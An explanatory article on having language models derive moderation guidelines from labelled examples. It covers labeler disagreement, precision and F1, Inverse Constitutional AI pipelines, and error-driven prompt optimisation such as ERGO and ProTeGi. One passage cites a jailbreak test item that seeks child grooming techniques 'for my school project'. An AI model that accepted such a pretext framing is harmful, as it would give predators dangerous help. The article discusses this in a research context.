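# Moderation guidelines written by language models from labelled examples

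## What labelled examples and written guidelines each do in moderation

Content moderation means deciding what users may post on an online service. Much of this work is harm classification, in which a person or program reads a piece of content and marks it harmful or harmless, or assigns it to a category such as hate speech or threats. The people who do this are called labelers. They usually work from guidelines, the full written list of rules, or principles, that a person or model follows to classify content.

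Platforms have traditionally written guidelines first and collected labels afterwards. Large language models make the reverse possible. A model, here called the rule writer, reads content that people have already labelled and lists the principles that seem to explain the labels. A classifying model, which may be the same one, then applies the list to new content. How far people should trust the list depends on what labels can convey.

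### A comment with two defensible labels

An Instagram user in Sweden posted a video in which a woman says she is a man-hater but does not hate all men. She explains that by man-hating she means condemning violence against women. She compares the fear of men to the fear of snakes, since many snakes are harmless but the venomous ones affect how people approach them all. Meta removed the video under its hate speech policy at the time, which prohibited "expressions of contempt" towards people on the basis of sex. Meta considered the word "man-hater" an expression of hate despite the woman's disclaimer. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in *Violence against women* (2023). It read the video as a whole and found that it condemned violence. Some members dissented and thought the video did express contempt.

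Working moderators contradict one another fairly often. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one case in seven drew conflicting decisions from different moderators. However, these communities had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, and nearly half of the disputed activity involved a bot, typically one that removed a comment that a human then restored.

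### Three ways to use the labels

A platform with several thousand labelled comments can train a classifier on them, put some in a language model's prompt, or have a model write guidelines from them.

Training adjusts a model's internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a classifier trained this way "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the harmful examples have in common. An outsider can inspect the training labels and the classifier's scores, but the parameters contain no readable criterion. When the policy changes, the classifier needs new labels and retraining, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that relabelling old data is often impractical. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) revised the policy for a set of 50,000 social media posts about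 hostility between men and women, which changed 10,000 labels. Their fine-tuned model's average precision and recall (defined below) fell from about 77% to about 65%. Trained classifiers are still fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI concedes that one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from a written policy.

Demonstrations are labelled examples placed directly in the prompt, with no rule drawn from them. Anyone can read them and replace one in seconds, but a reader cannot tell which feature of an example the model picked up. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reviews research in which demonstrations helped even when some of their labels were wrong, because they also show the model the format of the task, the kind of text to expect and the permitted answers. The order of the examples and the balance of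 labels among them also affect the output.

The model also has to process demonstrations every time it makes a decision. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared a full written policy with example posts on content from the platform Bluesky. With the examples, one open-weight model ran about 6.5 times slower and commercial models cost roughly three times as much. The examples included images, so the gap is probably smaller for plain text. Lu and colleagues' system avoids the prompt altogether by looking up similar stored cases and taking a majority vote of their labels. After the policy change, they relabelled the affected cases, and average precision and recall dropped by less than two points. Lu and colleagues work for a platform company and were testing their own method, and someone still has to do the relabelling.

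The third use of labelled examples is to have a model write guidelines from them. *CHAIRO* (2026) describes one such system. Its motivation is that direct prompting is sensitive to small changes of wording, while fine-tuning needs expensive labels and copes badly with rules absent from the training data. Whether a person or a model wrote the guidelines, people can read them and change a line they object to without retraining anything. The weak point is how a model applies the guidelines. According to Palla and colleagues, even turning paragraphs into bullet points can alter a model's outputs, and it is hard to verify that a prompt conveys what its writers intended. The usual check is to compare the model's decisions with human labels, so labels are still needed even when guidelines replace them as the model's instructions.

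### Intent, labels and text

People discussing model-written guidelines easily confuse what the labelers meant, the labels they gave and the text written to explain those labels. On a commercial platform, the intent that matters is often the company's, which the labelers are supposed to carry out. An earlier post by the same Swedish user is a case where all of these differ.

That post described an abusive relationship, gave a helpline number and included the statement that "men murder, rape and abuse women". Two reviewers examined it a total of seven times and found a violation every time. Meta later restored the post and told the Oversight Board that its policy was meant to allow posts that raise awareness of gender-based violence. Yet neither the public policy nor the internal guidance had a clear exception for such posts, and the internal guidance required reviewers to remove a statement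 about a protected group if its author had not made clear whether it was a generalisation. A rule writer given these seven labels would reasonably conclude that posts of this kind are violations. Its rule would predict the next reviewer's verdict fairly well but misstate what Meta wanted.

Moderation labels seldom come with reasons. In the Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023), six of seven reviewers had found death threats in posts that mocked the other side's position with lines such as "we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion". The Board considered none of the posts ambiguous. Meta could not explain the individual decisions because it does not require reviewers to document their reasons. A language model writing rules from such labels has to supply the reasons itself.

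Detailed guidelines can bring labels closer to a single intent. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. People who gave their personal view agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. A short definition of hate speech did not help (72.5%), but full guidelines raised agreement to 93.7%. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive, because it surveys what people believe, and the full-guidelines approach prescriptive, because it asks people to apply one stated belief. Descriptive labels may have no single set of principles behind them for a rule writer to find.

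### Why labelers disagree

Labels can conflict because annotators make mistakes in doing the task, because the policy wording is ambiguous, or because annotators have different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these sources because each needs a different remedy.

A collection of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people, contains rating mistakes. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had been offensive, even where the reply was harmless. Better training and quality control can fix such mistakes.

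An ambiguous policy needs to be changed. A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote a slur to discuss it, so two conscientious labelers can reach opposite decisions. In the chatbot conversations, some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and the instructions were unclear about whether that was good enough.

Differences in values are harder to isolate as a cause of disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three paid workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Where they split only between "hateful" and "offensive", most pairs who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted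 exactly the same ones. Carelessness is a poor explanation for this overlap. Different thresholds for hatred explain it better, but an unclear definition of "hateful" would produce much the same pattern. With three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds, the dataset cannot show which is the cause. If it is values, clearer wording will not remove the disagreement, and somebody will have to decide whose threshold to use.

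Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and value differences are hard to separate, and the man-hater video is an example. A sentence added to the guidelines could clarify whether a disclaimer cancels an expression of hate, but whoever wrote it would have to choose between Meta's reading and the Board's.

Most datasets hide all of this by keeping only the majority label. A reviewer's mistake then looks the same as a considered judgement, and a rule writer may turn either into a principle. Asking labelers to explain their decisions is of limited help because people often misreport how they reached them. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each labeler's rules from the labels alone, using Annotator Policy Models. Disagreement remains when language models replace the people. When five models labelled the same safety dataset, every pair disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the items.

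### Measuring agreement with the labels

The standard test of a list of guidelines uses held-out examples, labelled content that the rule writer never saw. A list tested on the examples it was written from could score well just by describing each one. Some teams also check guidelines against a golden set, a small collection of examples that policy experts have labelled with special care. OpenAI did this in the policy-writing loop it described in 2023.

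The invented counts below stand for a classifying model's decisions on 1,000 held-out comments.

| | Labelers: harmful | Labelers: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The 40 harmless comments that the model flagged are false positives, and the 20 harmful ones that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are harmful according to the labelers: 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful comments that the model caught: 60 out of 80, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

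F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.67 here. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, a model cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging almost nothing.

Accuracy does not offer this protection. The model in the table classifies 94% of the comments correctly, but a model that flagged nothing would get 92% right. Harmful posts are even rarer in real traffic. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts to be unsafe. On those posts, Bluesky's moderation system had perfect precision but a recall of 0.12, so everything it flagged was harmful, but it missed nearly nine in ten harmful posts. Its F1 was 0.22. The best model the researchers tested, gemini3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with example posts.

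F1 does not show whether a classifier errs mainly by flagging too much or too little. Another model in the same study, gemma4, had an F1 of 0.52 with the written policy and 0.47 with examples, but recall rose from 0.67 with the policy to 0.92 with examples, while precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. A platform worried about missed threats would therefore choose differently from one worried about silencing its users. The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so each one changes recall by nearly four percentage points.

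All of these measures treat the labels as correct. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on HateXplain's majority labels and found that it matched the label on 80% of the posts where the workers had been unanimous and on 58% of the rest. The overall figure of 69% hides this difference. On the disputed posts, an answer counted as wrong may be the one that the outvoted worker gave.

### Three questions to ask of a model-written list

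Testing the list of guidelines on held-out examples shows whether it predicts new labels. The results are most informative when they include precision and recall as well as F1, with contested items reported separately.

A moderation decision depends on more than the list of principles. The classifying model's own notions of harm also affect it, and so can the combination step, the procedure that turns several principles, which may conflict, into one decision. Much of that step's effect may not be visible in the text. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some communities have reclaimed as terms of pride or solidarity. Only systems that took their policy from the prompt responded to new instructions. Even in those systems, explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than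 their decisions. The general-purpose models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely. Still, a justification that cites the guidelines is weak evidence that the guidelines produced the decision.

A list of guidelines that a model writes from labelled examples may reflect the labelers' judgement or the model's prior, meaning what the model would have judged harmful before seeing any of the examples. Mazzoni and Failla describe a related distinction in research on demonstrations, between examples from which a model learns a new task and examples that only indicate which familiar task to perform. If the model's prior already matches most of the labelers' views, its list can predict their labels well even though the model learned almost nothing from them. Only the comments on which the labelers depart from the model's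 prior can therefore show whose judgement the list reflects.

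## How a model turns labelled examples into a list of principles

Programs that learn rules from data have long generated many candidate rules, then counted how much of the data each one explains. Older programs had to build their candidates from a fixed set of conditions, so a spam filter might learn that a message is spam if it contains the word "prize" and has a file attached. A language model can write a candidate as an ordinary sentence, such as "insults another user", which covers wordings that nobody thought to list. The drawback is that a model also has to judge whether the sentence applies to a given text, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLIE*.

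Deriving principles from past moderation decisions is appealing because those decisions may reflect criteria that the written rules leave out. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), a study of Reddit communities, reports that the rules a community posts rarely capture all the criteria its moderators apply.

### A pipeline built for pairs of responses

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) published the prompts and many of the resulting lists from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, so readers can follow the process in detail. Their data record which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Developers use such choices to train and rank chatbots, but the choices don't include people's reasons. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a technique in which a model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues reverse this process by trying to infer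 the list from the feedback.

Formally, they look for the list c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n.

Here p_o stands for the choices people made and p_M(c) for the choices a model M makes after reading the list. The list may contain at most n principles, and agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The formula does not include people's reasons for their choices. The score depends on both the list and M, since another model may interpret the same principles differently.

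No program can try every possible list of sentences, so the pipeline approximates the goal in five steps. It generates candidate principles, groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, tests those on the labelled data and filters them by the results.

### Choosing the examples and showing contrasts

The first step is to decide which examples to give the model and how many at a time. Findeis and colleagues normally give it one pair per request. When they tried five pairs at once, agreement improved on some datasets and fell on others. Yang and colleagues draw 20 examples at random for their first request, so the model can identify what several cases have in common.

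*CHAIRO* sorts the examples into groups of similar cases and derives its rules from those groups. Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried grouping on a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The method converted each pair of responses into numbers that represent its meaning, grouped the pairs by similarity and had a model write principles for each group. The groups followed the topics of the conversations rather than the preferences, and Kostolansky concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution. The same could easily happen in moderation, where a group of comments about immigration might contain hate speech, news reports and ordinary political argument. The rule writer could still use the contrasts within such a group if it also had the labels.

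The model needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because harmful examples also share features that don't make them harmful. If they all come from arguments about football, "mentions football" explains the labels as well as "threatens someone" does, and only a harmless comment about football can rule out the first explanation. The most informative harmless examples are therefore those that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a comment that quotes a slur to complain about it.

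People who infer rules by hand also compare contrasting examples. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, three coders inferred unwritten norms by comparing comments that members had rated high with comments they had rated low. The coders used the ten posts in each community whose comment scores varied most. In *From Errors to Rules*, Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026) revise a prompt by showing the rule writer both the examples it got wrong and the ones it got right. Without the correct examples, the model applies a new rule too broadly and changes decisions that were already correct.

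### Asking for candidate principles

Findeis and colleagues show the model the chosen and rejected responses and ask why the person probably chose as they did. The model must answer with several rules of ten words or fewer, each beginning "Select the response that". By default, the pipeline sends every pair through a neutral prompt and a second one, which states that the selection was meant to find bad responses and keep them away from users, and requests rules that name a bad trait. Findeis and colleagues added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced rules about both good and bad traits.

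These instructions shape the list before anyone has tested the labels. Ten words leave little room for an exception or a second condition. The model must also give reasons for every pair, including any that someone labelled by mistake.

*Democratic ICAI*, a later variant, tries to widen the range of reasons by having several personas debate each choice and drawing its principles from the competing arguments. In experiments on creative writing, it found more nuanced preferences than the original single pass did. The additional reasons give the later steps more candidates to test, but they still come from a language model and are not evidence of what the labelers were thinking.

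### Merging, testing and filtering

With two prompts and several rules per prompt, even 65 pairs yield hundreds of candidates, many of them nearly identical. To merge them, the pipeline converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for sentences with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into a set number of groups, and the pipeline keeps one randomly chosen sentence from each group. More groups mean more testing and higher costs, but with too few groups the pipeline may discard a good principle before testing it. The coders in the study of health communities also merged similar norms, but unlike the pipeline, they split norms that were too broad and discussed the final list until they agreed on it.

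In the testing step, a model reads each labelled pair along with the remaining principles. For each principle, it records which response the principle favours, or "None" if the principle does not apply. Comparing these votes with people's choices shows how many times each principle was correct, incorrect or irrelevant. Putting many principles in one request saves money, but the model's answer on one may influence its answer on the next.

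The filter then removes principles that are wrong more often than right, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five. Among the principles Findeis and colleagues tested on 648 human choices, one favoured the response with a numbered list. It applied to about 79 pairs and was right on 73% of them, for a net score of about +37. Another favoured the overly long response. It applied to about 521 pairs but was right on only 52%, for a net score of about +23. The numbered-list principle therefore ranks higher, although it applies to far fewer pairs.

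Findeis and colleagues found that these last steps are important, since agreement fell on every dataset when they skipped testing and picked principles at random. They estimate that a run on 30 short pairs cost about five cents in model fees.

One weakness is that the pipeline scores each principle separately, so the five it keeps might all explain the same easy cases. *RuleChef* (2026), a system in which a language model writes rules for finding items such as case numbers in text, checks the set as a whole. It removes one rule at a time, recalculates F1 and drops the rule permanently if F1 doesn't fall.

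*RuleChef* also measures each rule's precision on examples that were not used to tune it, whereas Findeis and colleagues test their candidates on the same pairs that produced them and save the unseen pairs for the finished list. Precision on unseen examples can still mislead if a rule matches only a few of them. One of *RuleChef*'s rules, meant to find quantities, had perfect precision after matching just two items, but it was a poor rule that also matched court case numbers such as 1432/03. For two correct matches out of two, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, is only about 0.34.

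### What changes when each item has one harm label

A principle for choosing between two responses only needs to state which quality to prefer. "Select the more polite response" settles most pairs without defining how polite a response must be. A harm label applies to a single comment, so the principle also needs a threshold. "Flag rude comments" does not supply one, and the labels show only which side of the threshold each example fell on. Single comments also lack the contrast built into every pair, so someone has to supply harmless comments for the rule writer to compare with the harmful ones.

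*RLIE* shows how the later steps work with single labels. Each rule votes +1 for the positive class, −1 for the negative class or 0 if it does not apply. Yang and colleagues discard any rule that votes on fewer than 20% of the training examples and keep at most ten. They then fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each rule a weight. For harm labels it would read

probability of harmful = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ),

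where z₁ is the vote of rule 1 and β₁ its weight, b sets the result when every rule abstains, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A comment counts as harmful at 0.5 or above. This formula is the combination step written out in full, so anyone can see how much each rule contributed. In Yang and colleagues' tests it was more reliable than giving the rules to a language model and asking for a decision. Their six tasks included spotting deceptive reviews and signs of stress, but not content moderation.

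Harmful comments are rare, which creates a problem that balanced pairs do not have. Of the 1,000 comments in the earlier table, 80 are harmful. Under Findeis and colleagues' scoring, a useless principle that always votes "harmless" would earn 920 correct votes and 80 incorrect ones, for a net score of +840. A principle that correctly identifies 40 threats and abstains on everything else would earn only +40. It would also apply to only 4% of the comments, so the 10% filter would delete it. Yang and colleagues rank surplus rules by F1, which helps with the scoring, but their 20% minimum is even stricter for rules about rare harms.

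A team can get round this by giving the rule writer roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments. Even then, if the harmful half is split equally among six kinds of harm, each makes up about 8% of the sample. A rule about one of them is kept only if it also applies to some of the harmless comments, or if the team lowers the minimum share of comments a rule must apply to. Net scores, like F1, also don't show whether a rule more often flags harmless comments or misses harmful ones.

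### What the lists contain

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, by Berlin and Swanda (2026) of the technology company Cisco, describes how complete guidelines for one category can be. Cisco's harassment document runs to more than 300 lines and has ten standard components. The company made it by merging a public definition, a workbook of reviewers' rulings and an existing prompt, not just labelled examples, and a model now redrafts sections when a person points out a wrong decision. The document is still a good standard for judging the shorter lists that models write from examples.

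A moderation policy begins with a definition of the category, which model-written lists often lack because prompt writers request traits and take the category for granted. Even a stated definition can be uninformative. For example, OpenAI's moderation service defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which leaves the reader to decide what harassing language is.

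Many categories apply only when several conditions are all met. For harassment, Cisco's document requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and classes a conversation as harmless if any is missing. A request to write a bomb threat with no identifiable victim is therefore not harassment, although another category may cover it. Cui and colleagues' system learned a similar rule from Ethos, a hate speech dataset: "True requires BOTH targeting based on identity AND dehumanization/threats", where "True" means hate speech. Findeis and colleagues' lists contain almost no rules of this type. A typical entry, "Select the response that is concise and to the point", names one loosely defined quality and sets no conditions.

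Exceptions cover content that looks harmful but serves another purpose, such as quotation or education. Berlin and Swanda added a ruling that threats quoted in news reporting or in moderation work do not count as harmful content. A rule writer can learn this exception only if the sample contains quoted threats and the labelers treated them consistently, and a sample of a few dozen examples may contain none.

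Hate speech rules also need a list of protected groups, which common sense does not supply. Cisco's short definition of hate speech includes socioeconomic class, but Cui and colleagues' system wrote from the Ethos labels that "economic status and occupation are NOT protected characteristics". A comment that demeans poor people could therefore be hate speech under one set of guidelines and not the other. Similarly, Meta's Llama Guard 3 protects people with serious diseases, whom OpenAI's definition does not mention. If the labelled comments include none about poverty or illness, the model writing the rules has to guess whether to protect these groups.

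Guidelines also need a default for unclear cases. Cisco's harassment document includes the instruction "Only flag when all required elements are unambiguously present", which accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. *Inverse Constitutional AI* puts its default in the prompt that accompanies the list of principles, instructing the model to choose at random when no principle applies. One version of the prompt adds that the model must not follow its own opinion. Random choice is tolerable between two chatbot responses, but platforms would not want to use it to decide whether to remove comments.

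The element most often missing is an order of precedence, which settles what happens when principles conflict. For this reason, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that "a flat list of principles is not yet an executable decision rule". The numbers in Findeis and colleagues' lists reflect how well each principle did in testing, not which principle overrides another. In *RuleChef*, by contrast, the rule with the higher priority wins, and precision breaks ties.

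A long document can have the same gap. Berlin and Swanda examined cases where leading models still disagreed after reading Cisco's guidelines. In more than 20 of them, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exception for educational content. They did not test which of the ten components improve decisions, so their work does not show that a list needs all ten.

### Principles that are too narrow or too vague

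A principle is too narrow when it describes the examples and hardly anything else. Findeis and colleagues generated one list from 12 choices made by a single user, and it included "Select the response that accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles". Another list for the same user had a principle about the word "plagiarism". This was partly because they had instructed the model to write specific rules for individual users and avoid generic ones. The 10% minimum also gave little protection, because a principle only had to apply to two of the 12 choices.

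Vague principles have the opposite fault of applying to nearly everything without settling the decision. Findeis and colleagues tested their pipeline on artificial data with known rules, one of which was to prefer lemon ice cream to raspberry. Some of the resulting lists included a principle close to this rule, which favoured a response offering "a citrus flavor option". One list contained "Select the response that mentions a specific flavor (lemon, raspberry)". Both responses in each of those pairs were supposed to name their flavour, so the principle could not be used to choose between them.

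Vague moderation principles include "remove comments that cross the line" and "consider the context". These are harder to detect than the ice cream principle, because a classifying model can supply the missing detail from its own prior and still score well in the testing step. Coverage figures don't reveal them either, since a vague principle applies to almost every comment. A better test is to have models from different companies apply the same principle. Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement between the models as a sign that the wording is incomplete, although models that share a prior may also agree on a vague rule.

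A principle can be too broad without being vague. A ban on the word "kill" is clear, but it wrongly flags "kill the lights". *Rule By Example* (2023) describes hand-written rules for hate speech as prone to being too specific, so that they miss variations, or too broad, so that they block harmless text with similar wording. Model-written rules have the same problem. Cui and colleagues' system learned to separate profanity from hate, which was right for most of the Ethos comments but caused it to miss some gendered slurs. A competing method with more general guidelines caught those slurs but wrongly flagged comments that were merely crude.

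### Two lists that fit the same eight labels

Even a list without these faults may not match what the labelers had in mind. The comments below are invented and set in a cooking forum that Dan belongs to.

| | Comment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You idiot, that's not a curry. | Harmful |
| 2 | Only a moron like you would boil a steak. | Harmful |
| 3 | Don't listen to Dan, he's a clown. | Harmful |
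| 4 | This recipe is idiotic. | Harmless |
| 5 | I disagree with you, the oven was far too hot. | Harmless |
| 6 | I'm such an idiot, I forgot the salt. | Harmless |
| 7 | My boss called me a moron for burning the toast. | Harmless |
| 8 | Thanks, Dan, that worked perfectly. | Harmless |

A rule writer might produce this list.

**List A**

1. Flag a comment that insults another member of the forum.
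2. Do not flag insults to food, insults to oneself or insults quoted from someone else.
3. If no principle applies, do not flag the comment.

It might equally well produce this one.

**List B**

1. Flag a comment that calls another person an insulting name.
2. Do not flag insults to food, insults to oneself or insults quoted from someone else.
3. If no principle applies, do not flag the comment.

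Both lists classify all eight comments correctly, and both have a clear condition, sensible exceptions and a default. But they give different results for a ninth comment, "The judge on last night's baking show is a clown." Under List A the comment stays up because the judge is not a member of the forum, while under List B it is flagged because the writer has called another person an insulting name.

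The two lists prohibit different things, so List B is not simply the stricter one. "Reading a recipe is clearly beyond you" is harmful under List A because it insults another member, but allowed under List B because it contains no insulting name. A forum using List A would protect its members from sneering and let them say what they liked about celebrities, while one using List B would moderate posts by the words they contain.

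Which of these the forum wants is a policy question that can't be determined from the eight labels. Real companies face similar questions. When Berlin and Swanda merged Cisco's three source documents on harassment, they found that the documents disagreed on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. People had to debate the matter and write down a ruling.

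More labels would help only with the cases they cover. If the forum's labelers marked the ninth comment harmful, that would rule out List A, but lists that treat sneering differently from List B would still fit the labels. If the labels leave ten kinds of comment undecided, and each kind can be harmful or harmless, then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of verdicts fit the labels equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different lists can reproduce the same choices, and that a principle that predicts people's choices may not be one those people used.

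List A and List B both score eight out of eight, so testing does not separate them. In Findeis and colleagues' pipeline, "insults another member" and "calls another person an insulting name" are similar enough that they might well be grouped together during merging, and the pipeline would then keep one of them at random. The wording of the prompt could also affect which rule is chosen, because a request for specific rules favours "member" over "person".

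The model's prior beliefs probably have the largest influence on the principles, because they determine which candidates it writes down. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) had GPT-4o write five rules for recognising unhealthy comments, once after seeing 30 labelled examples and once from only a description of the task. The best rule written with examples classified 70.0% of new comments correctly, against 70.3% for the best rule written without them. The examples raised the average accuracy of the five rules from 63.2% to 66.9%, so they seem to have reduced the number of poor candidates without improving the best one. The labels in that dataset may have matched what GPT-4o already believed, and newer models may make more use of examples. But a model that can write an equally good rule without seeing any labels would probably also rely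 on its own idea of an insult when deciding whether, for example, a baking judge deserves protection.

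## Experiments that revise the rules from classification errors

A ninth comment, about the judge on a baking show, separated two lists that had fitted the first eight labels equally well. A team can search for such comments systematically by having a model apply the current guidelines to more labelled content and collecting the decisions that differ from the labels. It then asks a model to revise the guidelines. Policy experts revise guidelines by hand in much the same way. Researchers who automate the cycle usually call it prompt optimisation, because the guidelines are part of the prompt, and they test it on many tasks besides moderation.

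### One round of revision

Cui and colleagues built the ERGO (Error-Guided Optimization) system at Amazon Web Services. It needs three sets of labelled examples. The rule writer receives the training examples. ERGO uses the validation examples to choose between versions of the guidelines, and doesn't use the test examples until the end. Each round has five steps.

1. ERGO takes the next 20 training examples from a list that it shuffled at the start.
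2. The classifying model labels them using the current guidelines.
3. ERGO separates the decisions that match the labels from those that do not.
4. The rule writer receives both groups. It explains which labels the classifying model confused and why, proposes rules to tell them apart, and rewrites the whole prompt, including the instruction, the rules and the demonstrations.
5. The classifying model applies the new version to all the validation examples, and ERGO records its accuracy.

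With 200 training examples, ERGO runs ten rounds and then returns the version with the highest validation accuracy. Each rewrite starts from the latest version even if an earlier one scored higher, so a bad rule can stay in the text for several rounds. ERGO draws its batches at random, whereas *CHAIRO* groups similar cases before writing rules.

The cooking forum shows why step 4 includes correct decisions. Suppose the forum uses List B, which flags any comment that calls another person an insulting name. The classifying model flags the comment about the baking judge, but the forum's labelers marked it as harmless, so the flag is a false positive. If the prompt contains only this error, the rule writer might add "Do not flag insults to people who are not part of the conversation". This rule fixes the error but also allows "Don't listen to Dan, he's a clown", which is about Dan but not addressed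 to him. If the prompt also contains the comment about Dan, marked as correctly flagged, that example supports a narrower exception, such as "Do not flag insults to people outside the forum".

None of the variants that Cui and colleagues tested leaves the correct cases out, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### ProTeGi and rewriting from errors alone

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, an early version of the loop that showed the rule writer only errors. ProTeGi took errors in groups of four and asked a model for four reasons why the current prompt could have caused them. The model then rewrote the prompt once for each reason and paraphrased the results to produce more candidates. ProTeGi tested the candidates on small samples of data, ran more tests on the promising ones, and kept the best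 four for the next round.

One of the four test tasks was to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI system break its rules. The starting prompt missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project". One rewritten prompt then asked whether a message was related to child grooming, so the attempt to correct one error had replaced the original task. Including a few correctly classified jailbreaks on other subjects alongside the error would probably have prevented this.

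ProTeGi's rewriting on Ethos, the hate speech dataset, went wrong in a different way. The classifying model had flagged a sarcastic comment about a prison sentence in New Zealand, which asked whether Muslim lives did not matter, but the labelers had marked it as not hateful. The model's diagnosis was that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit. Yet the rewritten prompt asked whether the text "contains language that targets a group" on grounds such as religion or gender, and did not mention sarcasm or indirect language. Pryzant and colleagues observe that the model did not use the diagnosis properly and redefined the concept from its "internal knowledge". A rule revised in response to a labeler's decision can therefore still come from the model's prior.

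Across the four tasks, ProTeGi raised F1 by an average of 15.3% over the starting prompt. On Ethos, scores hardly changed from round to round. In a separate test with 12 runs, ProTeGi's prompts reached 95% accuracy on Ethos, compared with 94% for prompts that a model had only paraphrased.

### Three rules for hate speech

Cui and colleagues ran ERGO on Ethos with 200 training, 100 validation and 698 test comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, wrote and applied the rules. It added one main rule in each of the first three rounds.

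| Round | Errors among 20 comments | Rule added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Hate speech requires both targeting based on identity and dehumanising language or threats. |
| 2 | 6 | Dismissing a condition in abstract terms is not the same as targeting people who have it. |
| 3 | 4 | Economic status and occupation are not protected characteristics. |

Accuracy rose from 68% to 86.8% after the first rule and reached 88.6% after the third. Cui and colleagues do not say whether these figures come from the validation or the test comments. They are probably validation figures, because the starting prompt scored 63.4% on the test set, not 68%.

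The jump after the first rule is weaker evidence for that rule than it seems, because the starting prompt only instructed the model to classify the input as exactly one of the listed labels. For Ethos these appear to be "True" and "False", in which case the prompt may not have mentioned hate speech. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was right 48.9% of the time with the starting prompt, no better than guessing. Almost any information about the task would have helped, and 20 randomly chosen demonstrations brought Sonnet to 85.6% on the test set without any revision.

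ERGO's final test accuracy was 88.1%, 2.5 percentage points higher than with random demonstrations. This means it classified about 17 more of the 698 comments correctly. This small gain may not come entirely from the rules, since ERGO also rewrites the demonstrations in the prompt.

### How the other methods compare on Ethos

Cui and colleagues also tested two well-known optimisers. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries a prompt on a few examples, has a model reflect on the results and then rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those examples, GEPA scores it on the validation set and adds it to a pool. Later revisions can start from any version that has the best score on at least one validation example, unless another version outperforms it across the board. A version that is mediocre overall but handles an unusual case well can therefore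 still be revised. On four tasks, none of which involved classifying harm, GEPA raised the average score of the small model Qwen3 8B by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when it always revised the version with the best overall score.

The second optimiser is part of DSPy, a toolkit for building systems from language models. The optimiser searches over combinations of instructions and demonstrations, scoring each on a small sample. A simpler method, APE, has a model propose several instructions, in this case five, and keeps the best.

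| Method | Test accuracy on Ethos | Standard deviation over five runs (points) | Average accuracy over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSPy | 88.4% | 0.48 | 85.7% |
| ERGO | 88.1% | 0.13 | 85.6% |
| GEPA | 87.0% | 1.25 | 85.4% |
| 20 random demonstrations | 85.6% | 1.55 | 85.6% |
| 20 varied demonstrations | 85.4% | 1.55 | 85.6% |
| APE | 63.4% | 11.5 | 82.2% |

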